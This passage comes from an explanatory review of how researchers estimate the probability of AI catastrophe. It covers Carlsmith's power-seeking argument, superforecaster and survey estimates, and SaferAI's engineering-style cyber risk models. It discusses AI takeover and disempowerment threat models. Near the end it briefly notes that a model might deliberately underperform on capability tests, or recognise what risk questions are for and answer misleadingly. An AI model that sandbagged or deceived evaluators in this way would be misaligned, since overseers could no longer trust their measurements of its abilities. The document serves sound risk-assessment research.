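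Comparing single columns can mislead, though. The first anonymous reviewer gives high-impact failures 10% and disempowerment 90%, while Aschenbrenner gives them 65% and 20%, yet their figures for the two premises together are similar, at 9% and 13%. Both expect people to correct misaligned systems, the anonymous reviewer mostly before the damage reaches a trillion dollars and Aschenbrenner mostly afterwards.

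Soares and Carlsmith also argued at greatest length about whether people would correct such systems. Soares thinks few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so the world may never get a warning shot of that size. If it did, he expects governments would waste it. He points out that Covid-19 cost the world around ten trillion dollars, and governments did not ban the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were far smaller and still provoked a strong reaction. He can imagine research bans and threats of war over large computing clusters if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. Neither example settles the question, but someone who changed their mind about it would have to change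 their overall estimate a great deal.

### The superforecasters' estimates

With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters to estimate probabilities for the same premises. They worked alone at first, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports their median estimates for the premises, in order, as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%.

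The superforecasters gave the first half of the argument a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and the second half a far lower one. Their medians for the first three steps multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, and their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They thought companies would probably build powerful systems that are hard to align, but they doubted that such systems would do enormous damage, and doubted even more that the damage would end in a permanent loss of human control.

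Multiplying the six medians gives 0.2%, while the group's median for the whole argument was 1%. These can differ because a median of products need not equal a product of medians. In separate questions, the group put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40% and, if it arrives by then, the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Those answers imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200, so much of the risk they see may fall after Carlsmith's deadline or outside his premises.

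Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also regards the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which he is less inclined to defer. But that premise explains little of the gap, since replacing their 40% with his 95% raises their product only from 0.2% to 0.5%. He did accept that, by Bayes' rule, their low numbers had to bring his estimate down a little, because high numbers would have made him more confident.

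### The multiple-stage objection

Multiplying a long chain of moderate probabilities always gives a small number, and Yudkowsky thinks people often end up with too low an estimate this way. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance. Six stages at 50% each multiply to 1.6%, which rounds to Silver's figure.

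By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the six stages. Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put Trump at 75%, according to *Multiple stage fallacy* on the website Arbital. The entry concedes that 2% may have been a sensible estimate in advance. The more likely error was assuming that a candidate who had beaten expectations four times would still have no better than an even chance at the fifth stage.

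Multiplying the probabilities of steps considered separately can greatly understate the total risk when the steps share a cause. Suppose that a catastrophe takes three steps, and that the world's institutions are equally likely to be careful or careless. Each step independently has a 10% chance of happening if they are careful and a 90% chance if they are careless. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, the institutions are more likely to be careless, so the second step then has an 82% chance. If both happen, the third has an 89% chance. The correct total is 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

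Soares believes that something similar happened to Carlsmith, even though Carlsmith states each premise as conditional on the earlier ones. Anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will choose values near 50%, which pushes a six-step argument towards 1.6% and a three-step argument towards 12.5%, whatever the subject. When Soares tested himself, he got 77% from three premises but only 69% when he quickly assigned numbers to all six, and he took the difference as a sign that he makes the mistake too.

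Carlsmith had anticipated part of this criticism. In an appendix, he reduces the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. He concedes that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also restates the argument as a list of ways in which humanity could be fine. Soares thinks this doesn't help, because any single item on the list is enough for survival. He would rather see survival written as a series of conditions that must all hold. If humanity needed three things to survive, with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, its chance of survival would be only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might not need all three, since even a mediocre research community could solve an easy version of the alignment problem.

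In the same exchange, Carlsmith argued that some claims do consist of many separate parts, and that a good argument should split where the parts are. For example, a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should get a very low probability. Dependence between steps can also lower the overall probability. Wallace suspects that nobody will be able to build APS systems without understanding AI goals and motivations rather well. If so, the first step being true makes the third less likely.

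*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) responds to Yudkowsky, who had used one of Kaufman's posts as a second example of the fallacy. Kaufman argues that two failures are too few to condemn step-by-step estimation. Businesses routinely use it to predict how many people will get through each stage between first hearing of a product and buying it, and Kaufman reports that this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a business can count how many people pass each stage and correct its estimates, and nobody can do that for the later steps of an AI takeover.

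Some people have estimated both the overall probability and the probability of each step, which allows a rough check on the size of the bias. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumes someone invents AGI. Their average direct estimate was 23.2%, and their average estimates for the steps multiplied to 18.7%. For the 14 respondents who called themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Kokotajlo's were 65% and 44%, and the superforecasters' were 1% and 0.2%. Multiplying the steps lowered the estimate by between a fifth and four fifths, though some of that difference may come from routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out. The largest gap is a factor of five, but Soares's estimate is about fifteen times Carlsmith's, so the two probably disagree mostly about AI and governments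 rather than arithmetic.

### Routes outside the chain

A catastrophe can also happen when one of the premises is false. A laboratory might build an APS system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one that did not look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith therefore calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

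Soares thinks the omission is much more serious. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe requires all six conditions, with Soares's argument that any one of several conditions would be enough. Lifland argues that avoiding disaster with one system does not make the world safe, because other developers will build more. He would therefore ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Carlsmith told Soares that he did not expect the omitted routes to account for more than half of the danger from power-seeking AI. Lifland seems to consider the risk outside Carlsmith's scenario moderate, since he gives that scenario 30% and an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind 35–40%.

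Listing many routes creates the opposite bias, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Suppose someone names ten mutually exclusive ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a modest-sounding 5%, for a total of 50%. If the right figure for each is 1%, the total should be 10%, but few people feel able to tell 1% from 5% for a scenario they have only just imagined.

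### Thorstad's doubts about the premises

Thorstad objects to the evidence for the premises, whatever their number. The argument depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek power because power helps with almost anything. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that Carlsmith's kind of argument needs a strong version of this claim, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. It is much harder to show that AI systems would want so much power that they would disempower humanity than to accept that some extra power would be useful for most goals. An earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges to mathematical results in this area, including one by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

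This criticism matters most for the most confident reviewers. Soares's 95% for alignment difficulty requires a strong argument that systems trained in roughly the present way will seek power, but so far people have offered informal reasoning and analogies with evolution. The criticism matters less for Carlsmith, who deliberately avoids modelling AI systems as maximising a mathematical function and gives the premise only 40%.

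It also does not justify Thorstad's own 0.1%. Even if nobody has shown that AI systems would seek power, a person needs some further reason to put the probability at one in a thousand. Even with Carlsmith's 40% in place of that figure, Thorstad's total would still be below 0.01%, mainly because he doubts that any disempowerment would be permanent.

### Bates's simulated worlds

Carlsmith and his reviewers mostly gave a single number for each premise. Bates, whose background is in health economics, instead gave each step a distribution of possible values. He drew a value for every step at random, multiplied the values to get the risk in one simulated world, and repeated this many times. More than half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%. His headline estimate was 1.6%, although simple multiplication had given 18.7% from the same survey.

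The three-step example shows how this can happen. This time, each step's probability is either 10% or 90%, decided by a separate coin toss, so there are eight equally likely worlds.

| Steps at 90% | Number of worlds | Risk in each |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

Half of the worlds have a risk below 1%, because a single low step makes the product low. The geometric mean of the eight risks, which is the eighth root of their product, is 2.7%. But the ordinary mean is 12.5%, and most of it comes from the one very dangerous world.

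The ordinary mean is the probability of catastrophe for someone who does not know which world is real. If a thousand people each faced one of these eight worlds at random, about 125 would see a catastrophe. When steps vary independently, the mean of the simulated risks always equals the product of the steps' means, which for the survey was 18.7%. A headline of 1.6% must come from an average that gives low-risk worlds more weight. Bates writes that "means are misleading", which is true for describing a typical world but not for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

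Bates borrowed the method from a study of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. The method works well there because people want to know the chance of finding no others, and many simulated galaxies can contain none even when the average number of civilisations across the simulations is large. The risk of an AI catastrophe is already a probability, so there is no further probability to derive from it.

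The assumption that the draws are independent is also questionable. Kokotajlo gives every premise at least 75%, and Garfinkel gives four of the six 50% or less. If worlds that are dangerous at one step tend to be dangerous at the others, the possibilities divide more sharply into safe worlds and deadly ones, and the mean rises. In the example, it rises from 12.5% back to 36.5%.

Bates's practical lesson holds despite these objections. If the danger is concentrated in a minority of possible worlds, research into which kind of world we live in is more useful than a more precise average. He singles out the question of whether people could stop an AI that had already gained substantial resources. Self-described experts gave an average probability of 76% that people would fail to stop it, compared with 57% among all respondents, and this gap accounts for most of the difference between the two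 groups' total estimates.

### The Analytica model

In 2023 the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model in Analytica, a program for building quantitative models from diagrams. Users can replace his numbers with their own distributions and see how the result changes. The model also includes simple ways to combine several experts' answers and to mix the result of the chain with an "outside view", an estimate from general considerations such as how often abstract arguments about the future turn out to be wrong.

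The team hoped that a shared model would help opponents find out where they differ, as one had in a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After decades of deadlock there, 20 of the 22 organisations involved used a model to help them agree on a plan, which California wrote into law. The comparison is optimistic, because those organisations were arguing about structures that anyone could inspect.

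A workshop on the model found problems with the premises that changing the probabilities would not fix. The premise about alignment difficulty combines the question of how likely someone is to build a misaligned system with the question of how hard it is to build an aligned one. Even if the premise is true, careful developers may have aligned systems that help defend everyone else. Anyone estimating the probability of high-impact failures must therefore average over worlds with such defenders, worlds that have had warning shots, and worlds in which a takeover happens too fast for either to matter. The threshold of a trillion dollars in damage also fit some scenarios badly. An AI that gained control quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, might never cause that much damage, and its takeover would then count as a safe outcome in the model.

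The participants thought Carlsmith's structure leans towards optimism because it counts any single false premise as survival. They did not want to replace it with a structure in which survival requires every condition to hold, since that would lean towards pessimism. They also suggested giving the outside view as much weight as the chain of premises, which was more than the model's default.

Carlsmith's chain of premises has been most useful for locating disagreement. It shows that Garfinkel, at 0.4%, and Kokotajlo, at 65%, differ mainly over how hard alignment will be and whether people could recover from a failure, and research can bear on both questions. But this comparison works only because both reviewers are estimating the risk from the same mechanism. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems do what their users ask, so people could permanently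 lose control even if premise 3 were false and Carlsmith's product were zero.

The calculation excludes misuse in the same way. Bates added a step to his survey asking for the probability that nobody would deliberately give an AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity. The average answer was 62.5%, implying a 37.5% chance that somebody would, and the calculation leaves out all of those scenarios.

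## Engineering-style risk models of particular scenarios

Nuclear engineers used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened at a large commercial reactor. The method multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, as Carlsmith did with his six premises, but it describes particular accidents in detail and takes many of its numbers from equipment failure records. Researchers have recently begun to build models of this kind for AI, mostly for cyberattacks.

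### How nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown

An assessment starts from initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power. For each one, engineers draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. They follow every branch to either a safe shutdown or a damaged core. To find the probability at a branch, they use a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller faults that would cause it.

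Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years on average and has two backup diesel generators. A generator is useless if it won't start (1%), has no fuel (0.5%) or is down for maintenance (0.5%). Any one of these faults is enough, so the fault tree joins them with an OR gate:

1 − 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 2%.

The plant loses its backup power only if both generators fail. An AND gate multiplies the two probabilities, which gives 0.04%. If grid power then has a 10% chance of staying off long enough to damage the core, the whole sequence has an annual probability of 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1, or 1 in 500,000.

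Engineers get the failure rates from tests and maintenance records for many similar parts. Since the records are limited, they give each rate a range of values and use Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws that Bates applied to his survey answers.

The calculation above assumes that the generators fail independently. But if both are in the same basement, a flood could disable them together. Adding a 0.2% chance that one cause disables both raises the probability of the sequence to about 1 in 83,000, six times the original figure.

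*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, as the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Regulators had previously argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by SaferAI, a nonprofit that builds risk models for AI, experts recognised in 1966 that a molten core could breach those barriers. Regulators then needed numerical estimates to argue that such accidents were very improbable.

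A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that WASH-1400's method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The Commission partly rejected the study's findings in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a series of seemingly minor faults. WASH-1400 had found that such faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The study was therefore more useful for identifying the sources of risk than for estimating its size.

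Part of the uncertainty comes from what engineers call the completeness problem, which is that a fault tree contains only the faults somebody thought of. Suppose the accident sequences listed for a plant add up to a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year. If the engineers also think there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked a sequence with an annual probability of 1 in 1,000, the possible oversight adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the total they calculated. Simulation doesn't reveal the gap, because it varies only the numbers already in the tree. Decades of operating nuclear plants have exposed many omissions, which engineers have added to later models.

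### From a test score to an annual loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), developed at SaferAI, sets out a six-step procedure for applying these methods to AI. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), uses the procedure to model nine kinds of cyberattack.

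The team first chose nine scenarios from the 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack type, preferring attacks that are already common. The one they studied most closely involves a criminal group of about ten people with around $1 million in resources. The group breaks into a firm of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application, copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom of about $100,000.

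The team then breaks the scenario into parameters:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

If AI raised each of the four factors by 50%, the damage would increase about fivefold. To estimate the probability of success, the team divides the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. The attack succeeds only if every modelled step succeeds, and each step's probability assumes that the previous one succeeded.

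In the third step, the team estimates every parameter for attackers who get no useful help from AI, using crime statistics, security firms' reports and past cases. A cybersecurity expert then reviews the estimates. To test this review, the team altered three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model, along with the reasons given for them, and told the expert that some values might be false.

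| Step of the attack | Original low, best and high values | Altered best value | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the firm's computers | 20%, 50%, 90% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25%, 70%, 90% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the firm's data | 75%, 90%, 95% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three changes, each time in the right direction, which Murray and colleagues take as a sign that the review works. But this was one expert, he knew to look for errors, and the alterations were large. The original ranges are also very wide. Multiplying the three best values gives 32%, compared with 4% for the three low values and 77% for the three high values. It would be unusual for all three to lie at the same extreme, and the simulation takes this into account. In its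 notes for all three steps, the team warns that the source material is weak.

The team then linked each parameter to a test of AI capability, using two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The team ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and selected five to represent different levels of ability.

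No data connect success on these tasks to success in real attacks, so the fifth step relies on experts. Given the hardest task an AI can reliably solve, they estimate how likely the criminal group is to complete a particular step of the attack with the AI's help.

The team collects the answers with the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first works alone, studying the question and giving an answer with written reasons. The group then discusses the answers, focusing on the largest disagreements. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, which need not match the others', and the organisers combine these second estimates. For every value, experts give the lowest and highest plausible figures, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level, instead of asking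 everyone for a 90% range, is meant to reduce overconfidence.

Finally, the team turns each expert's answers into probability distributions and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws all its values from the same expert. This keeps high values together when an expert gives them throughout, as Kokotajlo did for Carlsmith's premises.

### What the ransomware model found

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the ransomware study, and nine took part. The scenario had ten parameters and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. SaferAI estimates that this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

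The experts' answers implied that the best AI systems of October 2025 already increased the expected damage, and that a system able to solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks would increase it much further. Uncertainty about the damage also grew. In the simulations with AI, the average damage was higher than the damage in at least three quarters of the runs, because a minority of very damaging outcomes accounted for much of the average.

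The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit of 100%. One expert's value for attackers with AI was only a third of the value without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Each of the nine experts supplies a ninth of the simulated results, so one expert's misunderstanding can noticeably change the total.

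The model also showed where attacks were most likely to fail. Without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than spreading from one computer to another, but with the AI of late 2025, spreading became the bigger one. A security team can use such a finding to decide which defences to strengthen, even if it distrusts the model's figure for total damage.

Repeating the exercise for the other eight scenarios would have been too expensive, so the team simulated experts by prompting the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five different professional backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and in places their estimated increase in total damage was less than a tenth of the human experts'.

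For two of the eight scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts' answers implied that AI would reduce the expected damage. One reason they gave was that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues identify a second cause, which has nothing to do with hacking. For quantities, the model calculates an average from a low value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a high value *b*:

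average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6.

Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.5 million to $19.5 million. The average is then $4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at $1 million for an attack with AI but narrows the range to $0.5–1.5 million, the average falls to $1 million. AI then appears to prevent three quarters of the damage, although the most likely value hasn't changed. The simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way. The report presents its results as illustrations and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

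### Detailed questions or one direct question

A commenter on SaferAI's post doubted that the model's detail improves its estimate. He thought cybersecurity experts would do better if they were given a description of a new AI system and asked directly how much damage it would cause each year. They could then allow for effects that the model leaves out. For example, more criminals will attempt attacks if attacks become more profitable, and companies will spend more on defence if losses mount. The model treats the number of attackers as independent of their success rate and assumes that defences stay the same.

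SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about, and cited three older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved the answers. People answering one broad question may also have different attacks in mind without realising it. But the team conceded that multiplying the answers together might cancel the benefit. They could model the missing dependencies, but experts would then have to estimate those too.

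The commenter's best point was that if experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total damage, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. The organisers chose that structure themselves, so agreement on the details can hide the real dispute. SaferAI hopes to collect estimates for both the narrow questions and the total damage, and compare them. Until someone does, the total from a detailed cyber model deserves no more trust than a direct estimate from the same experts. The model's main advantage is that readers can see which assumption to dispute.

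### Cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control

Cyberattacks are the easiest case for these methods because they happen constantly and specialists broadly agree on the steps, but the data are poor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. If AI increased the worldwide cost by 10%, the extra $50 billion would be far too small to detect given that interval. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* likewise concludes that the data are too incomplete to reveal gradual increases caused by AI.

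Some cyber scenarios are much closer to a catastrophe than others. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) models self-spreading programs like WannaCry and NotPetya, which destroyed data around the world in 2017. The main bottleneck it identifies is finding flaws in widely used software that let a worm spread without any action by the user. Studying worms is more useful for estimating catastrophic risk than studying ransoms paid by small firms, but there are far fewer past cases to learn from.

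The general sequence for a biological attack is also fairly clear, since someone has to obtain or make a pathogen, produce enough of it and release it. The baseline probability is hard to estimate because no terrorist group is known to have started an epidemic with a sophisticated biological weapon. By the rule of three, fifty years without such an attack would rule out only annual probabilities above about 6%, and would set no lower limit. If experts agreed that AI made an attack five times as likely, the new probability could be anywhere from almost zero to 30% a year.

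Analysts can still ask conditional questions. Murray and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's estimate of how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The answer depends heavily on how many people would want to carry out such an attack, which a test of AI capability cannot measure. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to set a numerical limit for biological risk, though their method helped them identify what was missing.

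Loss of control is even harder to model because people dispute the steps themselves. To draw a fault tree for a takeover, an analyst must first decide whether AI systems would develop hidden long-term goals, which is the main question dividing Barak from Yudkowsky and Soares. Engineers can list the ways a pump fails because they designed it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have no such blueprint for an AI model, whose internal structure comes from training. Loss of control also has no historical baseline and no agreed catalogue of steps comparable to MITRE ATT&CK. An analyst could draw a separate tree for each rival account, but would still have to decide how to weight them.

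Murray and colleagues believe their method can be extended to loss of control, since such a scenario also has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. In the later discussion of its post, however, SaferAI agreed that loss of control is very different from the nuclear case and said it was pursuing a more qualitative approach. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. Much of gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would therefore fall outside its scope.

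If an AI model deliberately underperforms in tests, every parameter linked to those tests will be too low at once, much as a flood can disable both generators. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such underperformance, once included in the risk model, to matter more than any other parameter.

### What a 2026 workshop found unresolved

Jackson and colleagues, several of whom had helped build the SaferAI models, drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list the unsolved problems in this kind of modelling. Much of the criticism therefore comes from people who want the approach to succeed.

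To give meaningful answers, experts need to know both a field such as virology and how AI systems work in practice, and few people do. Using simulated experts would avoid this shortage, but it would be circular, because AI systems would be estimating the danger from systems like themselves. A more capable model might also recognise the purpose of the questions and give misleading answers. Agreement between simulated and human experts offers limited reassurance, because groups of human experts disagree and nobody knows which group is right.

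The link between test scores and harm is another weak point, because a benchmark doesn't measure how often criminals would use an ability or how much damage they would do. Abilities also tend to improve together, so a system that is good at writing malware is probably good at helping the malware avoid detection. Most risk models still treat parameters as independent, because otherwise someone would have to estimate the relationship between every pair, and there are ten pairs with five parameters and 45 with ten.

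Adding detail can make these problems worse. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justify very complex models, which can turn guesses about many small steps into a result that looks more precise than it is. The paper suggests that two models with very different damage estimates may still be useful if they rank countermeasures in the same order.

Researchers can check flood models against records of past floods, but they can't check a model of AI catastrophe this way until one has happened. They can test some parts of the model, for example with uplift studies, which compare how well two groups of novices perform a task, one with access to an AI system and one without. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before such studies, so that the results can count against their models. This would test individual steps, but it cannot show how many attackers exist, and no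 one can run a realistic version with a hostile state's best hackers.

### Adding the scenarios together

Anterola and colleagues calculate the extra harm from AI in each type of cyberattack and add the results. Expected losses can be added even when one type of attack makes another more likely, as long as no loss is counted twice, but double counting is easy. One of the nine SaferAI models covers criminals who steal and sell passwords, and includes the damage done by ransomware gangs who buy them. A ransomware model could include some of the same damage.

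An expected loss in dollars also doesn't tell analysts the probability of catastrophe. An expected loss of $10 billion a year could mean a loss of $10 billion every year or a 1% annual chance of losing $1 trillion. To tell these apart, analysts need to know how likely the extreme outcomes are. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the risk when rare disasters account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such disasters separately.

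Even perfect estimates for the chosen scenarios would leave out all the others. For ordinary cybercrime, an analyst could roughly correct for this. If the nine scenarios covered 40% of past losses, and AI affected the remaining attacks in a similar way, the analyst could multiply the result by 2.5 to estimate the total. An analyst can't do this for a global catastrophe, because there are no past losses from which to calculate the scenarios' share.

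Risk models can include a "leak" term, which stands for every route to the outcome that the model omits. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. This does little harm in a comparison of two defences against ransomware, but in an estimate of total AI risk, the leak term could be larger than all the other terms combined. Its value would also have to come from the kind of judgement that the detailed model was supposed to replace. Workshop participants suggested treating the results of many current methods as lower bounds on the total risk, but they are lower bounds only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high.

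Suppose engineers could model every misuse and accident scenario well, and that together these scenarios carried a 1% chance of catastrophe. Analysts A and B, who disagree about whether a takeover mechanism is real, might both accept this figure. If the risks are independent, A's total would rise from 20% to about 21%, and B's from 0.9% to about 1.9%. They would still be 19 percentage points apart, because the engineers' models provide no evidence about the mechanism they dispute.

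## Surveys and expert panels

Asking people is the quickest way to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe when the mechanism is disputed. Each respondent can weigh takeover, misuse and any other route privately and report a single total, so surveys produce numbers even where nobody can draw a fault tree. But the numbers depend on who replies, how the organisers word the question and which dangers each respondent has in mind.

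### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

For years the most quoted figures came from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Told to assume that such machines will exist at some point, every participant divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

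| Question | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

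For future AI advances with no time limit, the mean was about 16%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers.

Respondents asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general gave a median probability of 5%, while those asked specifically about loss of control gave 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. The share answering 10% or more was only slightly higher in the second group, at 51% compared with 47%, but this was enough to double the median because people tend to answer in round numbers. The difference looks like the familiar error of judging a specific story likelier than the broader event that contains it, but a four-point gap between samples of this size could also be chance.

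Wording mattered much more for dates. Participants who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on the question format. Graduates who saw example odds for rare events gave far lower estimates. AI researchers may be harder to sway, since they work with numbers. The researchers who had thought most about AI risk also gave higher probabilities than the others. If inexperience with small probabilities were inflating the answers, one would expect the opposite.

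The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and 2% in a separate 2019 survey of researchers from two of the same conferences. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean probability of such an outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Because these estimates changed so quickly, the 2023 answers are a poor guide to what the same people would say today.

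### The people who did not answer

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, and 15% responded. Of those, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Manski's calculation for missing patients shows how little this establishes about all the invited researchers without further assumptions. The share giving at least a 5% chance would be about 9% (0.15 × 58%) if everyone who did not respond would have given a lower figure, and about 94% if they all would have answered 5% or more.

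Even a moderate bias in who takes part could change the median. If researchers who would answer 5% or more were 1.4 times as likely to take part as the rest, the true median would be below 5%.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies to this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have based their decision to take part on the extinction questions. AI Impacts also paid participants, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit in disapproval. Grace's best evidence is that participants who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. These participants are unlikely to have joined out of concern about such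 outcomes.

That largely answers the charge that worried researchers inflated the result. Sceptics who refuse to take part are a separate problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. The three extinction questions did not state that assumption, and they produced similar answers.

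Grace knows of a few such refusals. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might account for 10% of the people who didn't respond, which she thinks is too high. Even at 10%, they could not move the median by themselves. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the participants, 53% of the invited researchers would still have answered 5% or more.

Even with a perfect response rate, a survey's estimate would depend on who was invited. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.38% among superforecasters to 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. Only about 10% of the participants in the AI Impacts survey had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Their answers are good evidence that worry was common in the field in 2023 but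 much weaker evidence about the probability of catastrophe, and Grace recommends treating them as rough estimates.

### What researchers worry about when nobody suggests an answer

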